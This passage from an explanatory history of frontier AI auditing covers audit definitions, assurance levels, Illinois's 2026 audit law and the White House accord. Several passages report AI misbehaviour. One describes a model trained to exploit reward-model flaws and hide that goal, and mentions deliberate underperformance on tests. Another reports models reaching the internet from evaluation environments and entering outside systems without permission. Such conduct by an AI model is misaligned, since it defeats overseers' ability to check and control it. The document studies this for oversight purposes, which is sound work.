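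The rules called for little more. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks. Eight called for disclosure of matters such as who chose and paid the examiners, and only two for disclosure of the examiners' access and resources. The researchers proposed an "audit card", a standard form on which examiners would state who they were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. They acknowledged that readers would still have trouble checking whether the entries were true.

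### What the developers' association calls it

Developers use their own terms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* does not use the word "audit". It lists three methods: benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials with human participants. It also sorts evaluations by their aim. "Maximal capability" evaluations measure the worst a model could do before its developer adds safeguards, "safeguard" evaluations measure what it can still do afterwards, and "uplift" studies measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task.

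The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) mentions auditing only in a list of subjects it does not cover, which includes "broader AI auditing practices" and checks of regulatory compliance. The report describes three services that outsiders can provide: confirming the developer's own assessment, testing the model with their own methods, and lending the developer expertise it lacks.

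Confirming a developer's claims closely resembles an audit. If a developer reports that its model fell just short of a dangerous threshold, an outsider can rerun the tests, ask whether a biology quiz measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, and trace the developer's reasoning from the scores to the decision to release.

An outsider who lends expertise, however, is closer to a consultant. A company that hired a biologist to help write its tests could truthfully say that a third party was involved in its assessment. The Forum says developers may arrange third-party involvement "where appropriate", and advises them to give assessors only the minimum information necessary. It also acknowledges that the field has no technical standards and few organisations able to do the work.

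### A definition that covers the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which gives assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets the standards that apply to it. For a frontier AI audit, the auditor must also be a third party with deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish.

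Under this definition, evaluation is part of the audit. An auditor might still ask a model 300 biology questions, but the score would be evidence for a conclusion, not the final product. The definition also covers both types of engagement that accountants recognise. Confirming a developer's claim that its model scored 72% resembles an attestation engagement, and judging the developer's practices against a standard resembles a direct one. Unlike ISO, Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audits as audits, because they consider internal teams too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders.

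The researchers want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company that made it. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. A company may have research models or special versions for certain customers that are riskier than the flagship product the auditor saw. After the audit, it may relax a filter or connect the model to new software, which changes how the product behaves without changing the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm once it has tools and a long task. A company may also protect its public service well but its training computers badly, which leaves the model open to theft. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

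Auditors would therefore examine the company's models and products, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes safety decisions and on what evidence. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing, so records of how the company used its hardware could reveal a model that nobody had mentioned.

The paper limits audits to harms that can be traced to what a company did or failed to do. These are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and problems that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The glossary lists biased output, the original subject of the fairness auditors, as one cause of unintended behaviour. The paper excludes gradual effects on society as a whole, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

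### Four levels of assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor sees more information and relies less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor might reach | What the auditor could still miss | Possible from (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | No evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
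| 2, moderate | Months; more detailed model outputs, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rule for this release | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; the internals of all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
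| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records from the hardware | The company is within an agreed limit on computing, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; compromised chips | Perhaps late 2027 |

The invented developer from the start of this history, which promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 75% on a biology test, shows what each level adds. At level 1, an auditor could put private questions to the model and compare the results with the company's 72%, but would mostly rely on the company's account of how it had trained the model and what else it had built. At level 2, the auditor would rerun the company's test, check that the tested model was the one on sale, and ask staff whether anyone had discarded unfavorable results. At level 3, the auditor should also discover if the company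 was using another model internally that scored 85%. Only at level 4 could the auditor be confident of finding that model even if the company had tried hard to hide it.

The highest level draws on arms control rather than accounting. The authors think governments might one day need audits at this level to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

They equate the accountants' reasonable assurance with their level 2, which seems generous to level 2. Financial auditors giving reasonable assurance must consider fraud as well as error, though they often miss fraud, whereas a level 2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

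The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and the dates in the table assume that large investments would begin soon. Level 1 was already "the peak of current practices". In one of the first examples, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. METR examined the company's methods and evidence and read an unredacted version of the report, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions. According to the paper, even the deepest access that any company was known to have given outsiders included only one staff interview.

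The paper is not quite consistent about whether METR's review was an audit. It calls the review one of the first audits at level 1, but also says that frontier AI auditing as it defines the term "does not yet exist". It acknowledges that level 1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, and includes it as a starting point. So for work that evaluators were already doing, the main change was the name. The work itself changes at level 2, where the auditor has to find out whether a company does what its policies say.

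### Searching a model for hidden goals

AI systems, as well as companies, could deceive auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will eventually have to allow for systems that try to undermine the audit. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, already used "auditing" as a technical term for searching a model for goals or behaviour that it does not reveal.

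*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, summarises the best-known example, an "auditing game" by Marks and others in 2025. One team deliberately gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. For example, a reward model might overrate recipes that contain chocolate, and a language model that aimed only for a high score would then add chocolate whether or not the user wanted it. The team also trained its model not to admit that it was exploiting such flaws.

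Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model by questioning it, studying its inner workings and searching its training data. Several teams found the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

This exercise involved one model and a handful of teams, so it cannot show how often auditors would miss a hidden goal, but it supports the argument for deep access. A company at level 1 would only make statements about how it had trained its model, and the paper's description of level 2 does not list training data among what an auditor would see. Auditors at either level might therefore be in much the same position as the team that failed.

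Other researchers have since run auditing games with models that deliberately do badly on tests. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI "auditor" holds simulated conversations with another model and a third model scores the transcripts. *AuditBench* (2026), whose name combines the vocabularies of auditing and evaluation, is a benchmark that compares techniques for this kind of auditing on models with hidden behaviours.

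This use of the word requires none of the four features of an audit. A developer's own staff can audit its model for hidden goals, and nobody outside has to rely on what they find. The work is more like a detective's search than a check against published criteria. But because the researchers in these games planted the problem themselves, they can measure whether the auditors find it, which would be useful to any auditing profession.

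### Who now used the word

*Frontier AI Auditing* had 48 authors. Three worked at METR, which had not considered itself an auditor in 2023, and two at Apollo Research, which already called itself one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who worked at the research institute GovAI, had also co-written the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on evaluations for extreme risks. Other authors included Stephen Casper, first author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), and Anka Reuel, who had worked with him on audit cards. Brundage had led the 2020 report that recommended both audits and red-teaming.

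The overlap is greater among organisations than among individuals, and it does not prove that METR or anyone else had officially changed its vocabulary. The authors state that signing the paper does not imply that they agree with all of it or that their employers endorse it. Still, people who had made evaluations central to AI safety were now describing evaluation as one part of a larger job. People from insurance and product testing had joined them, including staff of the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which grew out of a laboratory that tested electrical goods.

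Brundage also founded an institute to promote the idea, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched on the day the paper came out. He had worked at OpenAI for seven years, until October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes his conclusion that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. It plans to study how audits should work, run pilot projects with companies and argue for policies that would create demand for audits, but it does not intend to become an audit firm.

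AVERI's own position shows how hard it is to be independent in this field. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no executives, and that no donor provides most of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered it free use of their models. AVERI discloses all this and, as a think tank, does not need an auditor's independence, but it hopes to influence the standards by which others would audit those companies.

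### Who would pay, and who would be qualified

Brundage and colleagues raise most of the objections to their proposal themselves. One is that companies would pay their own auditors, an arrangement that critics of evaluations had attacked for years. They would forbid fees that depend on the result and consulting for the same client, which had earned Enron's auditor $27 million, compared with $25 million for the audit itself. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs. They rejected a ban on all shareholders because so many experts own shares in AI companies that too few might be left to do the work.

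Under these rules, auditors would still want to be hired again. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited six frontier developers for equal fees and had no other business would receive about 17% from each. The paper suggests that AI might need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also take work outside frontier AI. It lists other possible sources of money, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence about which would work. It calls for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. In the meantime, the critics' main objection still applies to any audit that a company buys.

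Another difficulty is the shortage of auditors. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety, and Kahn points out that the companies they would audit can hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage proposes combining people from accounting firms, computer security companies, AI safety groups and universities, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole job. The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States set up after Enron. This body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

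No such body existed as of January 2026, but METR, AVERI, RAND and five other organisations had started the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and covers matters such as who did the work, what access they had and what they may publish. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a gold standard. AEF-1 would fill some of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in evaluation reports, but it doesn't license evaluators or bar those who break it from practising.

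### What to audit against

An audit needs criteria, and the paper acknowledges that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. It proposes that auditors use the company's own safety policy, applicable laws and industry practice. But the laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy, without specifying much of its content. Companies' policies often treat only very extreme cases as unacceptable risks, and their claims about safeguards are often vague.

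Verification avoids the problem only if the company has made a definite claim, which can then serve as the criterion. According to the paper, outsiders did little verification, partly because companies had not made claims specific enough to verify. An auditor can test a promise to block 99% of a defined set of requests, but can check almost nothing in a promise of "robust safeguards."

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to define their own measurements and criteria. This freedom is useful in an evaluation because it stops the developer from choosing an easy test, but it is riskier in an audit. Auditors with different criteria could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company could hire the more lenient one. The researchers want an oversight body to keep criteria comparable between audits. Until one exists, a conclusion at level 1 or 2 means only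 as much as the company's own commitments.

### Who could rely on the result

Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary was fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may. This would be a large change from 2023, when ARC could only record what OpenAI had not let it do.

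The paper leaves open whether an investor or customer who relied on a careless audit could sue. It is more concerned that auditors would face too much liability. A small audit firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an unwelcome finding. The paper therefore suggests limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor responsible for harm.

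Buyers and insurers could demand audits without any change in the law, and the authors want governments to require them for some of their own purchases. But some developers sell little or nothing to such customers, so the authors doubt that markets alone would get every company audited. They leave open whether governments should require audits of all frontier developers. They think private firms should do most of the auditing under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because no single institution should have all the power over AI.

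### Cost and speed

The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and about $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading developer. A million dollars is 1% of the $100 million training cost at which California's vetoed bill would have applied. The paper concedes that small companies might abandon a product because they could not afford even a modest audit, and that an audit can delay a release. It proposes matching the audit level to the risk, automating some of the work, and having all frontier developers take part so that careful ones do not fall behind.

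Frequent product changes are a harder problem for auditors than cost, because a company can change its product the day after an auditor signs the report. Under the proposal, each report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions change. None of the 20 reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample stated such conditions. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new models when they appear, and use software to watch for changes in products that people use every day.

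An accountant auditing last year's figures doesn't have this problem, because those figures don't change. In AI, nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an auditor has to look again. Most of the continuous monitoring also belongs to level 3, which the authors did not expect before 2027. They acknowledge that a level 1 conclusion is soon out of date and gives little information about the company as a whole.

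## Laws and company pledges call for outside auditors, 2026

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. California's legislators had deleted a similar clause from their own bill ten months earlier. From 2028 the largest developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require transparency and reporting but not audits.

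LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, both in late May. Anthropic and OpenAI backed it, according to the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). Technology companies had opposed California's clause, but the Illinois version may have been easier to accept because each developer chooses its own auditor and writes most of the rules the auditor will apply.

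### Auditing a company against its own rules

The audit requirement in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased decisions about jobs or housing, which fairness researchers were the first to audit.

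From 2028 each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company will then apply, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't specify which thresholds or safeguards are good enough, so the auditor judges the company largely against its own framework.

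The hypothetical developer from the start of this history could easily pass such an audit. It promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 75% or higher on a biology test, and its new model scored 72%. The auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the score and applied its rule, and could then report compliance. The auditor would not judge whether 75% is a sensible threshold, because the company only has to have a threshold and describe it.

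If the model had instead scored 78% and the company had released it without the safeguards, the auditor would have reported a deviation, and the state could have sought a penalty. But the company could have avoided this by raising its threshold to 80% before the release. It would then have had 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might have learned of the change only after the model was on sale.

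The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because they risk a penalty if they break a precise promise. An auditor can point out vague wording, but nobody in Illinois has the job of approving a framework before it takes effect.

The audit covers only the section of the law that contains these duties. The auditor does not have to check whether companies follow other sections, which require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. However, the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

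The same section requires a large developer to disclose, with each new model, how far "third-party evaluators" took part in assessing its risks. Illinois legislators therefore distinguish evaluators, who test models if the company invites them, from auditors, who check the company whether it wants them or not. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, uses a third term for the audits, "independent verification".

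### Who may audit, and who may read the report

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The law does not require the auditor to have a licence or accreditation.

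American accountants already call their rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards". Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, which is why the Malackowskis write that the law describes a profession that does not exist. A testing group such as METR has the technical knowledge but not the accountants' rules, and the reverse is true of an accounting firm. The law's wording slightly favours the accounting firm, because a firm can hire the experts it lacks and the person who signs the report need not be one of them.

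Illinois's independence rules are looser than those for platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which restrict both consulting for the client and length of service. Illinois has neither limit and does not define "financial interest", so a consultancy that helped write a company's framework in 2027 might be able to audit compliance with it in 2028, depending on whether a court considered its consulting fees a financial interest.

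The developer also pays the auditor directly. Illinois will collect fees from developers to cover its cost of running the law, and legislators could have paid auditors from the same fund. In the randomised trial that critics of AI audits cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately under a similar arrangement.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary," including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect real secrets, but auditors normally keep working papers so that a colleague or an inspector can check how they reached their conclusion. The law also includes no explicit right to run tests on the model. An auditor who doubted the company's 72% could argue that rerunning the test was reasonably necessary,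 but the company could disagree.

The audit report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Few of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed this much.

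The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions. Brundage and colleagues had proposed that auditors confirm that the public summary is fair, but Illinois does not require this. A company that published a misleading summary would still risk a penalty for making a false statement.

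The law does not make clear whether the state can ever see the full report. One clause gives officials access on request to the report "with redactions", while another exempts any "unredacted version" in their possession from freedom of information requests. The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit or to follow the company's own framework. For any company large enough to fall under the law, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the law, and a company can keep selling a model after a bad audit.

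The audit may matter more as evidence. If the attorney general did sue, a signed report from an auditor who had seen the company's records would give the state a strong start. A favourable report could protect the company, because the law excuses false statements about safety that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company could cite the auditor's opinion as grounds for its statement.

### Washington still asks for tests

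A month before Pritzker signed the Illinois law, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises its aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and strengthening the defences of government and private computer systems. In early August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework under the order with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), a post on Goryachev's own website, companies can submit advanced models to the government for testing up to 30 days before release.

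Thirty days would be enough for the first two tiers of the British institute's tests, but not for the third. Goryachev also mentions a "classified threshold". Keeping a threshold secret may be sensible if publishing it would help an attacker, but then only officials with clearance can use it as a criterion. Customers and investors could not use it to interpret a result, even if the government told them a model was below it.

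Federal testing of this kind could not replace the audits Illinois requires. A developer may satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal rule only if that rule also requires incident reports and independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

Anthropic had drafted its own federal bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

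The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups the year's proposals under "third-party assessment", a general term for work by outsiders who "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify" AI models or systems. The choice of verb can still matter to a developer, because an evaluator without a licence or a set of rules can stop at reporting what a model did, while an auditor under the Illinois law has to sign a statement about whether the company complied. The Center also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. This difficulty affects a compliance audit less, because much of the evidence is records of what the company decided and when.

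### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

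The signed text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, goes through its "four layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
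2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same question from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed the White House commitments of 2023, which called for outsiders to attack models, whereas in 2026 outsiders are to examine the company's controls. The 2026 arrangement closely resembles the one Schuett recommended to AI companies in 2023. It would be familiar to an accountant, apart from the words "or evaluator".

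Recent incidents help to explain the change of subject. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from the company's evaluation environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing, and one at OpenAI led to a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluations themselves had become a source of danger, so someone had to check how the companies ran their tests as well as evaluate the models.

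Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Questioning the model would not have revealed this to an outsider, but interviewing staff and reading the company's e-mails might have. This is probably the best practical argument for auditing companies as well as evaluating models.

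The accord's criterion is much weaker than its structure. The examiner assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company wants its filter to block 90% of dangerous biology requests. If an examiner sends 1,000 of them and the filter blocks 910, it is operating as intended, although 90 dangerous requests got through. Accountants who examine a company's controls can also be asked whether the design suits its purpose, which here would mean asking whether 90% was enough. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and write safety standards, which may produce a shared answer, though one written by the companies themselves.

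The ban on unintended hacking is a better criterion because a single incident is enough to show that something failed. But it covers only one danger, and an incident proves the failure only after it has happened.

The companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball. He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", though the accord he had just signed calls for this. When he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices and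 might have been the natural agency to enforce a public promise.

The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball cites this view when discussing legal liability, which the accord changes little. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and a court could decide it without the accord.

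### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the first ones after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it now owns.

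The word "evaluator" is missing from Stan's list. In September a company could choose an auditor or an evaluator, but in December it promised an auditor. The White House may only have been shortening the phrase, and the deadlines don't exclude a testing group that calls itself an evaluator.

A larger problem is that the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would use. An accountant following the IAASB's rules would ask to see the criteria before accepting an assurance job. A firm that signs a contract in December could usefully spend January advising the company on its standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice.

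The companies had four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor. That is enough time to sign a contract, particularly with a group that already tests the company's models, but not to establish an auditing profession. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31 and still have no audit report a year later.

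### What outsiders may publish

Two of the signatories had publicly supported outside review before the accord. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In private the two companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Reuters also reports that the talks were changing quickly, so the companies' positions may have changed since.

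The companies worry that "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and see far more than a tester who only sends questions to a model, could carry trade secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable when both companies are seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars and may soon sell shares to the public. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

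Having company employees observe the evaluators would make leaks less likely, but the observers would also hear what the evaluators ask and whom they ask. A worried engineer is less likely to speak openly in front of a colleague who reports to management. A compromise would be to have observers present when evaluators handle code or weights but not when they interview staff.

The effect of the second measure depends on whether it applies to individuals or organisations. Accounting firms audit competing companies by giving each client a separate team and binding everyone to confidentiality. An evaluation group with enough staff could do the same if the rule applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, each group could embed with only one developer at a time. A small group could then depend on that developer for nearly all its fees, far above the share at which other professions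 begin to worry about independence.

Even without leaks, companies and evaluators can disagree about what to publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator might find that a certain kind of message gets past a model's safeguards 30% of the time. Publishing the message would help attackers, and publishing the safeguard's design would help competitors. The evaluator could publish the 30% figure without revealing either, unless the company also considered its failure rate secret.

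The September promises do not settle who decides such a case. A company could let evaluators write whatever they like and still remove passages afterwards as trade secrets. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report suggests one solution, since METR could publicly judge the redactions. Having an outsider judge the cuts would protect the secrets and still let readers know whether the company had hidden anything important.

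Under the accord, the examiners report to the board committee. None of the four layers includes publication, although the signatories wrote that the arrangement would give customers and the public confidence. Accountants usually try to make sure that the people meant to rely on a report are the same people who receive it, but the accord expects the public to rely on reports it may never read.

### Accountants offer their services

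In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules requiring accreditation would bring her customers and keep out some competitors. Fortune states this at the top of the article.

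Her criticism is still right. One company could meet the December deadline by hiring a research group with deep knowledge of models but no auditing rules, another by hiring an accounting firm with strict rules but little knowledge of models, and a third by hiring a consultancy that had designed the controls it was about to examine. All three would have an external auditor, but readers would have no reason to trust the auditors equally. Raji and colleagues, who had no audits to sell, made much the same complaint about audits of hiring software in 2022.

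Desai also says a favourable report can be accurate and still mislead. An evaluator may agree to a narrow scope and find no problems within it, and customers then take the result as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. They should also have enough access to evidence and be free to report findings that the developer dislikes. Desai, who heads an assurance firm, accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically able to assess every part of an AI system.

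The accounting profession has begun to combine the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), some of whose staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy, using the AICPA's published criteria. Companies that store other people's data routinely commission these reports because their customers ask for them. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter.

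In this offering, unlike in the accord, the accountant works under professional rules and someone other than the client has written the criteria. Quarterly tests also partly address the problem that a conclusion about an AI product soon goes out of date, although a developer can change its product many times in three months.

But the offering serves businesses that buy AI agents and want to know whether the agents will protect their data and behave reliably. A government could not use it to learn whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether a developer had hidden a dangerous model from its auditors. Accountants have criteria for data protection and reliability because customers have asked about them for years and are willing to pay for answers. Frontier developers' most dangerous models may have no customers, if the companies keep them for internal use.

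### The law and the accord compared

| Feature | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Examiner must be "independent", with no definition | No financial interest on either side; no fee that depends on the result; no limit on consulting or length of service |
| Auditor standards | None | "Generally accepted" auditing standards and demonstrated competence; no licence |
| Criteria | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Duties in the law, above all the company's own published framework |
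| Legal effect | None; the board committee gets the report | Signed report, published with redactions; the state can seek penalties; no private lawsuits |

The Illinois law comes much closer to a professional audit than the accord does, and is stronger on every feature. Its largest advantage is in criteria, even though companies write most of them in both cases. In Illinois, a company's framework is a public document that it must follow, so readers can see the rules and an auditor can find breaches. Under the accord, a company's intentions might not be written down anywhere an outsider can read, and the company could change them after seeing how its controls performed.

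The accord has two advantages over the law. It takes effect a year earlier, and it explicitly assigns a board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find. In Illinois, the auditor recommends improvements to the company's policies, but the company need not adopt them if it is willing to risk a penalty.

Most of the signatories will probably fall under the Illinois law too, so both arrangements are likely to apply to them from 2028. A company that hires an auditor in December 2026 will have worked with that firm for a year by the time Illinois requires an auditor, and will have little reason to change. The law requires auditors to follow accepted standards and best practices without defining them. A court deciding what counted as accepted would look at what auditors of frontier developers had done, and the first of those auditors will be the ones the companies choose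 in the last weeks of 2026.
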